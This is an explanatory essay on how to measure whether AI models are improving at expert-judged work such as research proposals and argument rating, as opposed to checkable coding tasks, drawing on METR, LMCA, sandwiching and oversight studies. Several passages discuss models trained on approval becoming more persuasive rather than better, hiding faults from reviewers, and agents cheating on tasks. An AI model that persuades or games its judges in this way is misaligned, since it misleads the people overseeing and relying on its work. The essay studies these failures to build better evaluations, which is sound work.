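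Rubrics written by experts can also be harder to satisfy without improving the answer. Warmth or good formatting can't meet a criterion that requires an answer to name a particular drug interaction. HealthBench's physicians put 22.5% of the weight on errors and unwanted content, compared with 8.6% in the automatically generated rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues used. A model trained on HealthBench's criteria would therefore lose more points for padding its answers with false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model that way, so their results don't show how much the extra penalties would help.

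The best argument for training on approval is that it sometimes improves results on tests that had no part in the training, as when chat training improved mathematics. Arena's November 2026 work on AI-built apps is a similar case. An AI agent tried out each app, so an attractive design alone would not have earned a good verdict. The developers used only the agent's verdicts as the reward, and the trained model gained 50 Arena points, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 57%.

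### How to tell better work from more persuasive work

A rise in approval can have either cause. Suppose training raises raters' approval of a model's answers from 55% to 65%.

| | Before training | After, if the work is better | After, if it is only more persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Correct answers that raters accept | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers that raters accept | 30% | 30% | 50% |
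| Overall approval | 55% | 65% | 65% |

An evaluator who sees only the last row can't tell the two cases apart. Including some questions with known answers would show which case it is, if the model treats those questions like the others.

Evaluators can plant faults in research proposals to make up for the lack of known answers. The old and new models could each write a proposal around the same flawed experiment, such as one without a control group. If reviewers notice the flaw less often in the new model's version, training has made the model better at hiding faults, whether or not it has also improved its ideas. Evaluators could also give some reviewers ten minutes and others a day and a statistician's help. If the new model's lead is smaller among the reviewers with more time and help, that lead probably came from persuasion.

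During training, a developer can compare the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another company. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains why the change in the gap between their scores is more informative than its size at any one time. A judge that is always half a point too generous has a constant bias, which can't make its scores rise while the other judge's fall. If the training judge's scores do rise while the other's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. If both judges' scores rise, the work may be improving, or the judges may share a weakness.

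An evaluator can find out how much of a model's lead comes from style by having an editor rewrite both models' outputs to the same length and format. If reviewers then no longer prefer the new model's proposals, its ideas were probably no better. The same result would mean something different for short stories, because style is part of what makes a story good. For stories, the evaluator could ask readers to judge twenty by each model instead of one, since readers may enjoy a twist the first time but be bored with it by the tenth.

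## How large the gap was in late 2026

By November 2026, several organisations had tested leading models on both checkable and judged work. Most found that models did worse on judged work, but how much worse depended heavily on what they compared the models with.

### Time horizons

METR measures progress on software tasks with a time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent should complete with a given probability. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks first, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. The agent then attempts each task six times, software scores the results, and reviewers check runs in which the agent may have cheated. METR then fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

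chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is eight hours and b is 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks, 50% of eight-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

According to Newsroom America, METR's original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, or rising eightfold each year. METR's older tasks could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours, so it needed longer ones. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

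Progress can be uneven even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

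METR designed these tasks to be self-contained, with success criteria that software can check. It calls them "cleaner" than most paid work, which depends on other people and on knowledge of the project. The human times also come from people new to the task, who are slower than employees who already know the code.

### METR's judged tasks

Kinniment and colleagues also gave models two judged tasks related to AI research: designing new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored, and rating philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than humans at rating arguments.

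The same summary reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings conflict if the bar was usefulness, but not if METR set it lower, for example at a design worth developing further. Either way, models improved at this task during the year. The judges all worked for METR, so another organisation's researchers might have rated the same designs differently.

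METR had seen a similar contrast in single models. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. On a separate open-ended research task, the model chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a "substantial step" above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results in a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly.

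### LMCA

Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) is a dataset for testing how well models rate arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which covers questions that people can make progress on by arguing, though they have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for settling them. The topics include ethics, decision theory, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. METR (2026) included LMCA among five tasks for Claude Opus 5.5.

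Cooper and colleagues think it is easier to agree about arguments than about conclusions. For example, philosophers have not settled whether utilitarianism is correct, but they can agree that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to someone who defends utilitarianism only for finite cases.

Each item has a position text, a critique of it, and one or more experts' ratings of the critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions.

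| Dimension | What the rater estimates |
|---|---|
| Centrality | how much the position depends on the claims under attack |
| Strength | how far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | what proportion of the critique is true |
| Clarity | how precisely a careful reader can tell what it argues |
| Dead weight | how much of it adds nothing to the argument |
| Single issue | whether it keeps to one point |
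| Overall | how good the critique is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the extent to which the critique refutes the whole position. A critique that half refutes a claim on which half the position depends scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Cooper and colleagues compare only the products because raters often divided the same product differently between centrality and strength. One rater might see a weak attack on an important claim where another saw a strong attack on an unimportant one.

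One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better critique objects to the second premise. If all her beliefs are true, then whatever she believes people ought to do, they ought to do, and that is a moral claim. Emery Cooper, the dataset's main rater, and the AI model Claude Opus 4 gave these scores:

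| Dimension | Mistaken critique: Cooper | Mistaken critique: Claude Opus 4 | Better critique: Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Correctness | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Single issue | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Two other experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0 and 0.05, and the better critique 0.95 and 1. Many LMCA items have no single right score, but on this one the experts could explain exactly what the model got wrong.

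One of the paper's two scoring methods calculates a loss by adding up the weighted differences between the model's ratings and the expert's, so 0 is a perfect match. The weights are 0.5 for the overall rating, 0.2 for the product of centrality and strength, 0.1 each for correctness and clarity, and 0.05 each for the other two dimensions. Claude Opus 4's loss on the mistaken critique is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.73. GPT-5, the best model in the paper, had an average loss of 0.211 over the dataset.

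The other method compares critiques of the same position. The penalty for putting two critiques in the wrong order is the difference between the expert's scores for them, so reversing critiques scored 0.9 and 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.7. GPT-5's average penalty was 0.080 per comparison, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

These results date from September 2025 and use a dataset of 951 critiques. Epoch AI describes a larger version from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 expert ratings. A model's score on the larger version is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. LMCA's creators estimate an agreement ceiling of about 85.

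Scores on the two versions aren't comparable. Correlation is more lenient than squared error in one respect, because a model that rates every critique 0.3 too high can still have a perfect correlation. This may matter, since only a few leading models in the first version had a smaller squared error on the overall score than they would have had by always giving the dataset's average.

### One main rater

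Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the first version. The next most active rater, Caspar Oesterheld, rated 211. A model's score therefore mainly measured how closely it agreed with one person. The larger version has 679 more ratings than critiques, so at least 782 of its critiques, or 54%, have only one rating.

This matters most when the main rater is in the minority. One critique targets the position that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. It argues that a person born without legs and a person whose government removes their legs at birth are equally unfree to walk. Cooper, the main rater, gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three other experts gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. They found the comparison more convincing than she did, and discussion didn't resolve the difference. A model that rated the critique 0.73 would be close to the other three but would lose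 points when scored against Cooper.

To find out how typical this was, Cooper and colleagues chose 52 critiques at random. Four people rated all of them, and two more rated some. They then discussed and revised their ratings, both in writing and in seven or eight hours of meetings.

| Ratings | Average distance from the panel's final average |
|---|---|
| Experts' initial ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 |
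| Experts' final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| Cooper's initial ratings | 0.123 |
| Cooper's ratings after checking them, before discussion | 0.077 |
| GPT-5's ratings | 0.169 |

Cooper's ratings moved 37% closer to the final average when she rechecked them, before she had seen anyone else's. Some of the initial disagreement therefore came from mistakes that a second look could correct. The researchers had told everyone to change a rating only for reasons to do with the argument, and just three large disagreements remained at the end. The panel even largely agreed on the strength of a critique whose conclusion they disagreed about.

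GPT-5 was further from the final average than the experts were, but the comparison favours the experts because their ratings helped set that average. High agreement after discussion may also not extend to other panels, as in the simulated NIH reviews. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results.

Cooper also rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest model raters. This probably removed real mistakes, but it could favour the models. Suppose she had misjudged 20 critiques, and a model's ratings differed from hers on 15 of them but contained the same mistake on the other five. Rechecking the 15 would correct them and raise the model's score, while the five shared mistakes would remain and still count in the model's favour.

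The ceiling of 85 corresponds to ratings with a reliability of about 0.72 (0.85 squared), compared with roughly 0.3 for a single peer review. LMCA's experts had a detailed rubric and short texts. The critiques were also easier to tell apart, because models wrote about half of those in the first version and many of the model-written ones were plainly weak. A wide range of quality raises reliability, just as a narrow range lowered it in the NIH studies. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also score well by recognising style, since the long critiques they wrote themselves were almost always strong.

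Giving models extra reasoning made little consistent difference in Cooper and colleagues' results, which is a small clue about the cause of the gap. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's ranking loss from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes were well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that developers had trained this reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it did not carry over to philosophy. The models are now old, and an experiment that varied the training would be better evidence.

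### Two standards for the same code

Comparing coding with philosophy changes the task as well as the method of marking. METR's *Research Update* (2025) avoided this problem by marking the same code with both automated tests and human reviewers, who judged whether a software project could accept it without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for faults in the core function, tests, documentation, formatting and general quality. On 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but wasn't easy to use as it was.

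Eighteen tasks are too few to estimate the size of the gap. In a later METR study, which The Decoder describes, four experienced developers reviewed 296 AI-written contributions from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automated tests. At that rate, a model whose code passes the tests 80% of the time would produce acceptable code about 40% of the time.

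Many of the rejected contributions had not fixed the underlying problem. Better tests could have caught these faults, so only part of the difference came from judgements about things like style. Developers also reject some human-written code, so a fair comparison would include human contributions that pass the same tests.

### Employees' tasks at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue.

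In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the second report with that main title, described where agents still performed unevenly. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. This is consistent with the September announcement, which did not promise success every time. If success fell with task length as in the example curve above, agents that completed 46% of three-hour tasks would complete about 10% of tasks lasting three eight-hour days.

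Agents didn't always do better on tasks with checkable results than on tasks that require judgement. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Software can test much of that code, while deciding whether a training run looks healthy can take judgement. The tasks' length, complexity and need for knowledge of the company's systems may have mattered more than how easy the results were to check.

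In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared OpenAI's figures with time horizons that others extrapolated from METR's plot and general benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the one for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold difference is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months.

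Some of this difference comes from how the two measures count time. If an employee needs two hours for a task that would take a newcomer six, METR would count it as a six-hour task. Adjusting for that would reduce the 33-fold difference to 11-fold, or 14 months. Naam was also comparing real results with extrapolations, which might be wrong even for the kind of task METR uses. The comparison is good evidence that benchmark horizons overstate what agents can do in a company, but it shows little about how much of the shortfall comes from judgement.

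The same is true of Epoch AI's October tests on its own staff's work, because those tasks also mixed judgement with gathering context and running experiments. No model met the employee standard in those tests.

### Research judgement with a measurable result

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models choose experiments, found a more favourable result. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, a model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a fixed coding agent carried them out so that differences in coding ability wouldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate was steady, models first matched the best human attempts less than four months before Opus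 5.5.

Choosing an experiment takes judgement, but Jaffe and Sherburn could score the choices by their results, without anyone deciding whether an experiment looked promising. Their finding is evidence against the idea that models are bad at research judgement in general. It is compatible with Mythos 5's poor choices in METR's open-ended task, because that task required the model to decide which measures of success mattered. It also doesn't show that models can choose a research question whose value will be clear only years later.

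### Whether the two kinds of ability rise together

In June 2026 Anthropic described AI capabilities as rising together, which would make progress in mathematics and coding a reasonable guide to progress elsewhere. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed instead that performance on judged tasks follows a lower curve.

The curve for judged tasks could run parallel to the higher curve for checkable tasks or fall further behind it. Suppose the time horizon for checkable tasks doubles every four months and is now 32 times as long as the one for judged tasks.

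| Judged tasks' time horizon doubles every | Ratio now | Ratio a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 32 | 32 |
| 8 months | 32 | 91 |

In the first row, Anthropic and Ord are both right. Ability on checkable tasks and ability on judged tasks rise at the same rate, with judged tasks staying 20 months behind. In the second row, progress on checkable tasks becomes a steadily worse guide to progress on judged ones. A single measurement of the gap can't distinguish between the two cases.

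The evidence that abilities rise together comes partly from LMCA. Newer and larger models from the same company usually rated arguments better, even though philosophy has no automatic checker. A GPT-4 model from January 2024 had a ranking loss of 0.152, only a little below the 0.173 for random ratings, while GPT-5 had a loss of 0.080. METR's finding that models improved at designing evaluations is further evidence.

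Evidence for a widening gap is less direct. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. It did not find acceleration on another benchmark, WeirdML V2, but had only about a year of earlier data to detect it with. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than expected from extrapolating METR's plot, but this covers only four months, and the employees' tasks included plenty of coding.

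Together these results support Ord's claim that the curve for judged tasks was lower in 2026, except where someone could score the judgement against a quick result, as in *TasteVal*. They don't show whether the curve was also rising more slowly. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The main measurements used these standards:

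| Study | Task | Standard | Human reference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, time horizons | self-contained software tasks | automatic scoring | time taken by skilled professionals | horizon doubled about every four months |
| Kinniment and colleagues | designing AI evaluations | METR researchers' scores | METR's quality bar | none useful, though newer models "borderline above the bar" |
| Kinniment and colleagues | rating philosophical arguments | human ratings | human performance | below human |
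| Cooper and colleagues | rating critiques (LMCA, 2025) | mainly one expert's ratings | a second expert's loss of 0.139 | GPT-5's loss was 0.208 on the same critiques |
| METR, as reported by The Decoder | fixing software | developers' decision to accept or reject | developers' usual standards | about half of the code that passed tests rejected |
| OpenAI, as reported by Udinmwen | two-to-four-hour research tasks | completion without human help | length of the task | 46% completed |
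| Hong and colleagues | Epoch AI staff's own work | rubric and employee standard | work acceptable from an employee | 65% of criteria met, no work acceptable |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | choosing experiments | results achieved per unit of computing power | best attempt among 24 experts | 2.3 times as efficient |

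## What a closing gap would demonstrate

In late 2026, models mostly scored lower on work that experts judge than on checkable work. If the two scores became equal, AI might have learned to choose research directions as well as it writes code. But equal scores could have other causes, and an evaluator must first decide what counts as equal.

### Scores without a common unit

A model's score on checkable tasks is usually a pass rate, while its score on judged tasks is often a correlation with experts' ratings. The difference between the two numbers has no fixed meaning, because a pass rate of 0.60 means that the model completed 60 of 100 tasks, but a correlation of 0.60 doesn't mean that it judged 60 of 100 arguments correctly.

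The figures in this example are invented. An earlier and a later model take the same two tests, and noise in the experts' ratings caps agreement at 0.85.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on checkable tasks | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Correlation with experts on judged tasks | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Raw gap | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Correlation divided by the ceiling | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Gap after dividing | 0.13 | 0.01 |

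Dividing by the ceiling seems fairer, because even a model that reproduced the panel consensus exactly would score only 0.85 on average. The gap then almost disappears, but this result depends heavily on the estimated ceiling. If the true ceiling is 0.90, a gap of 0.06 remains. If it is 0.80, the later model appears to be 0.05 better at judged tasks than at checkable ones.

An evaluator could also compare how far each raw score falls short of 1. The earlier model fell short by 0.60 on judged tasks and 0.40 on checkable tasks, a ratio of 1.5. The later model fell short by 0.20 and 0.05, a ratio of 4. Someone could therefore use the same four scores to report that the gap had narrowed a little, almost closed or more than doubled.

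Using pass rates for both kinds of task would not solve the problem, because nobody has shown that equal gains in pass rate reflect equal gains in ability. Going from 85% to 95% may take a much larger improvement in ability than going from 60% to 70%, or a smaller one, depending on the tasks in the test.

Time horizons have the same difficulty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on METR's software tasks, and that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Measured in hours, that increase is larger than all previous AI progress combined, but it amounts to about one and a quarter doublings.

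Stretching a test's scale doesn't change the order of the scores. Suppose human experts pass 90% of the checkable tasks, and a single expert's ratings correlate with the panel's average at 0.64 (the figure for averages of two raters with a ceiling of 0.85). Then the earlier model scored below the experts on both tests, and the later model scores above them on both. But this doesn't show that the later model is equally good at both kinds of task, since it may be slightly better than the experts at one and far better at the other.

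Human working time could serve as a common unit, though an imprecise one. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizons for checkable and judged tasks were both wrong by that much, in opposite directions, the ratio between them would be wrong by a factor of about five. The trend in the gap may therefore be more reliable than its size. This may not hold if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

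### Six explanations

Even with a perfect scale, the gap could close for at least six reasons, and several could operate at once.

| Why the gap closes | What else an evaluator would expect to see | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The work really improves | The gains hold up with new judges and when people put the work to use | Later outcomes |
| Models learn the panel's shared taste | The gains are much smaller with other judges, and correctness does not rise with approval | Items with hidden answers, planted errors, panels from rival schools |
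| Noise hides remaining differences | Models look closest to experts where the experts disagree most | Blind repeats, results by level of agreement |
| Checkable scores reach their maximum | The checkable score stops rising and the judged score catches up | Harder checkable tasks |
| Judges change by using or imitating AI | New ratings of old items are closer to the models' ratings | Raters without exposure to AI |
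| The test keeps only tasks on which experts agree | Agreement rises and the number of judged tasks falls | A fixed task list |

### Items with hidden answers

An evaluator can test whether a model's work has improved or the model has only learned the judges' taste by having a panel rate items whose answers the evaluator knows but the panel does not. This resembles sandwiching, an experimental design that *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed for research on supervising AI. Researchers choose a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a second group, the experts. The first group tries to get good work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then judge how well that group did.

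Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with multiple-choice questions, so an answer key could replace the experts. They used exam questions from MMLU, many of them specialised, and questions from QuALITY about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question. They could question an AI model as much as they liked before answering.

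| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, using its best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90% | 94% |

The model's help made people more accurate, but it also raised their average confidence on MMLU from 54% to 80%. On the 84 MMLU questions where the group's combined answer had the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Some participants accepted false claims because the model made them sound plausible. The experiment was small, with results from four people for each test. Bowman and colleagues also told participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model, but a panel judging research proposals doesn't get that feedback.

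An evaluator could apply this design to a closing gap by having the panel judge the earlier and later models' answers to hard questions with known answers, using the same procedure as for judged tasks. If approval rises but accuracy does not, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, the models have learned to persuade.

Newer versions of sandwiching don't need an answer key. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users without enough software expertise guide a model towards a result they can't fully specify. An expert then judges how close the model came to what the user wanted, and the researchers compare this with what expert supervision would achieve.

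Both versions need a source of judgement better than the panel. People mostly agree on the standards for medical advice, as one comment on Cotra's post points out, but not on ethics. Another comment suggests creating the difference artificially by giving capable people too little time or withholding relevant facts. This would show whether hurried reviewers approve research proposals that careful reviewers reject, but not whether the careful reviewers are right.

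*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that current methods of supervising AI by splitting a hard judgement into easier ones assume that one person can judge each part correctly. But experts will still disagree about some parts, such as how much a particular experiment reveals about whether another AI system is scheming. According to the paper, splitting is useful as long as people can judge the parts more accurately than the whole, but the paper leaves open how often this is true in AI alignment research.

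Cotra also asks what to do when a model is better than every human judge. She tentatively answers that techniques that have worked in several subjects, and for people at several levels of ability, should keep working when a model moves slightly beyond the best experts. This is reasonable for a small step, but less so for a subject very different from those tested.

### Planted errors and unlisted merits

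An evaluator who plants an error knows where it is, so they don't need a better judge to find it. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Tampered ML* to test models as judges of research. They reconstructed experiment designs from papers that leading machine learning conferences had selected for talks or special mention. An automated process then made a copy of each design with one flaw. The median design was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. In about a fifth of the pairs, the flawed design changed something else along with the method under test, so nobody could tell which change had caused the result.

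Each model judged 1,858 pairs in both orders and got credit for a pair only if it chose the sound design both times. Random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly in about 66% of single comparisons but got both orders right on only 43% of pairs.

Models sometimes preferred the flawed design because it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. One model accepted a design that leaked information because the leak was disclosed. Good proposals often have these features, so a model that had learned reviewers' taste without understanding experiments could make the same mistakes. If a panel gave models higher scores over time but the models got no better at spotting planted flaws, learned taste would be a likely explanation.

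The test makes the best models look somewhat worse than they are. Human checkers estimated that 86% of the pairs were valid, so a perfect judge who guessed on the rest would score about 90%. Ebadian and colleagues also removed pairs that were easy for some models.

Evaluators can plant merits too. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which studies AI judges in wargames, proposes adding good behaviour that the rubric does not list, such as an honest refusal or a justified safety warning. A judge that had learned only the rubric would give no credit for it. In a research proposal, the evaluator could add an unusual control experiment that rules out a rival explanation, and see whether the panel or a model judge gives credit for it.

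### Panels from rival schools

A developer that hires experts from one school of thought may teach its model that school's preferences. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes two checks for an AI judge. The developers first establish that experts can apply a written standard consistently, then test whether the judge reproduces their decisions on new examples. A judge could pass both checks and still share a mistake with every expert on the panel, because neither check compares the experts' decisions with anything outside the panel.

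A rival panel can provide that outside comparison. Suppose schools A and B each give a model's proposals an average of 5 out of 10. The developer trains one copy of the model on A's ratings and another on B's, and both schools then rate both copies without knowing which is which.

| | School A's rating | School B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Trained on A's ratings | 7.0 | 5.5 |
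| Trained on B's ratings | 5.5 | 7.0 |

Each copy's rating rises by two points from the school whose ratings it learned from and by half a point from the other, so three quarters of the two-point gain is specific to one school. The half point could come from better work or from a taste both schools share, such as a liking for fluent prose.

The test doesn't show which school is right. If A's standards are better, the copy trained on A's ratings has improved by more than half a point, and B's experts have failed to notice.

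### Noise and small samples

Noise affects the common measures in opposite ways. It lowers a model's correlation with a panel, which widens the raw gap. It also pulls win rates against human experts towards 50%, which makes a weak model look closer to human level.

In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts judged each of ten pairs of reports written by AI research systems. A model judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. If experts split in the same proportion on every pair, 58% agreement would imply a 70/30 split, and a judge that always gave the majority verdict would agree with individual experts 70% of the time. The model judge may therefore have learned the majority's taste, or it may have recognised better reports more consistently than a typical expert. The result may also be due to chance, since the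 95% interval for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

If judges often contradict themselves on blind repeats, the evaluator can average more readings or give the judges more time, then measure the gap again. A real difference that noise had hidden should become clearer. Reporting results separately for items on which experts agree and items on which they disagree, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend, can also help reveal such a difference.

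Even with consistent judges, a short test can't show that a gap has closed. In the invented example, a correlation of 0.80 based on 200 items has a 95% interval from 0.74 to 0.84. The adjusted gap, estimated at 0.01, could then be from −0.04 to 0.07, even if the evaluator knew the ceiling and the pass rate exactly.

### When a checkable test runs out of hard tasks

A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so once a model passes nearly every checkable task, the gap between its pass rate and its judged score can close even if its ability on checkable work is still growing faster than its ability on judged work.

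Cotra wrote in March 2026 that METR's software tests were nearly at this point. Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that METR can set an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and that Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. The apparent acceleration in AI progress at the time could have been real or a statistical artefact.

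Kinniment and colleagues have since added harder tasks. This is the right way to measure ability on checkable work, but it complicates the comparison with judged work. Suppose the later model in the invented example passes 95% of the old checkable tasks but only 50% of a harder set. The gap seems to have reopened, although the model hasn't changed. A fair comparison would require making the judged tasks harder by the same amount, and there is no unit for measuring that. A workable approximation is to choose new tasks of both kinds that take human experts about equally long.

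Judged scores also have a maximum. A model that reaches the maximum on both tests, scoring 1.00 on the checkable one and 0.85 on the judged one, has an adjusted gap of zero. If a later model is much better at programming but no better at judging arguments, it will get the same two scores.

### Judges who use AI

Human judges can also move closer to the models. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested what happens when people label subjective material after seeing a model's suggestions, in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Annotators who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the distribution of labels. Models scored significantly better against these labels.

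Showing raters a model's suggestions can raise its score substantially. Suppose that raters working alone agree with a model on 60% of items, and that they switch to its answer on half of the rest after seeing its suggestions. Agreement rises to 80% although the model is no better. Rechecking only the ratings that differ from a model's can have a similar but smaller effect. This may have happened when LMCA's main rater rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from strong models.

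Hiding the model's answers prevents direct copying. *Thumb on the scale* proposes having two wargamers rule on 40 cases without seeing the AI judges' rulings. All the AI judges in the study ruled more generously than the players' own stated odds implied, and the human rulings would help show whether those judges were too lenient or well calibrated.

Hiding the AI's answers from judges doesn't help if they have already absorbed its habits from reading and writing with it every day. An evaluator can check by asking current judges to rate old items that a similar panel rated before AI tools were common. If the new ratings are closer to the models' ratings than the old ones were, either the judges or their field has changed. A second panel of people who rarely use AI would help tell which, though they may also differ in age or specialism.

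Judges may improve by learning from AI. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, participants answered more questions correctly with a model's help. Items with known answers can show whether judges who use AI have become more accurate or only more like the AI.

### Which tasks stay in the test

Suppose a test has 100 judged tasks. Experts agree closely on 40 of them and are divided on the other 60. A model scores 0.90 on the first group and 0.50 on the second, so its average is 0.66. If the organisers drop the 60 divisive tasks, the average rises to 0.90.

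Organisers can have good reasons for removing tasks on which judges disagree. Low agreement may mean that a question is badly worded, and Omar and colleagues advise against using their test where human agreement is below 0.2. But the divisive tasks may be the ones that require the most judgement. Fixing the list of tasks before anyone sees the models' results prevents the average from rising just because tasks were removed. If the organisers must remove a task, they can report the scores with and without it.

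The list should also fix which tasks count as judged. *TasteVal* made choosing experiments checkable by scoring the results, and *Tampered ML* did something similar for reviewing designs by planting known flaws. If evaluators move each task out of the judged group once they find a way to check it, only tasks that nobody can check will remain. The gap could then widen even if the models don't change.

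Developers may train on a published list of tasks, and that training alone would raise the scores. The organisers can keep the tasks private but publish how many there are, what kinds they are and how well experts agree on them.

### Later outcomes

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, followed research ideas from proposal to result. In their earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet above ideas from human researchers. Si and colleagues then randomly assigned 43 of the ideas, 24 from AI and 19 from people, to researchers who each spent about 100 hours carrying out the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects on the same ten-point scales.

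| Measure | Human ideas: before | Human ideas: after | AI ideas: before | AI ideas: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored AI ideas higher than human ideas on all four measures before anyone tried them, and lower on all four afterwards. Scores for AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on every measure. When each idea counts as one data point, the final lead for human ideas could be due to chance. Scores before and after the work were only weakly correlated in most cases, so the first reviews were poor predictors of which ideas would turn out well.

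An evaluator with only the first set of ratings would have concluded that AI had overtaken experts at proposing research. The result comes from an old model and doesn't show how a model from late 2026 would do. It still depends on judgement, but the later reviewers rated finished papers and could see whether a method had worked, whereas the first reviewers had to guess. If a newer model's lead survived this kind of test, that would be strong evidence that the work had improved. Si and colleagues needed roughly 4,400 hours of experts' time to test 43 ideas this way.

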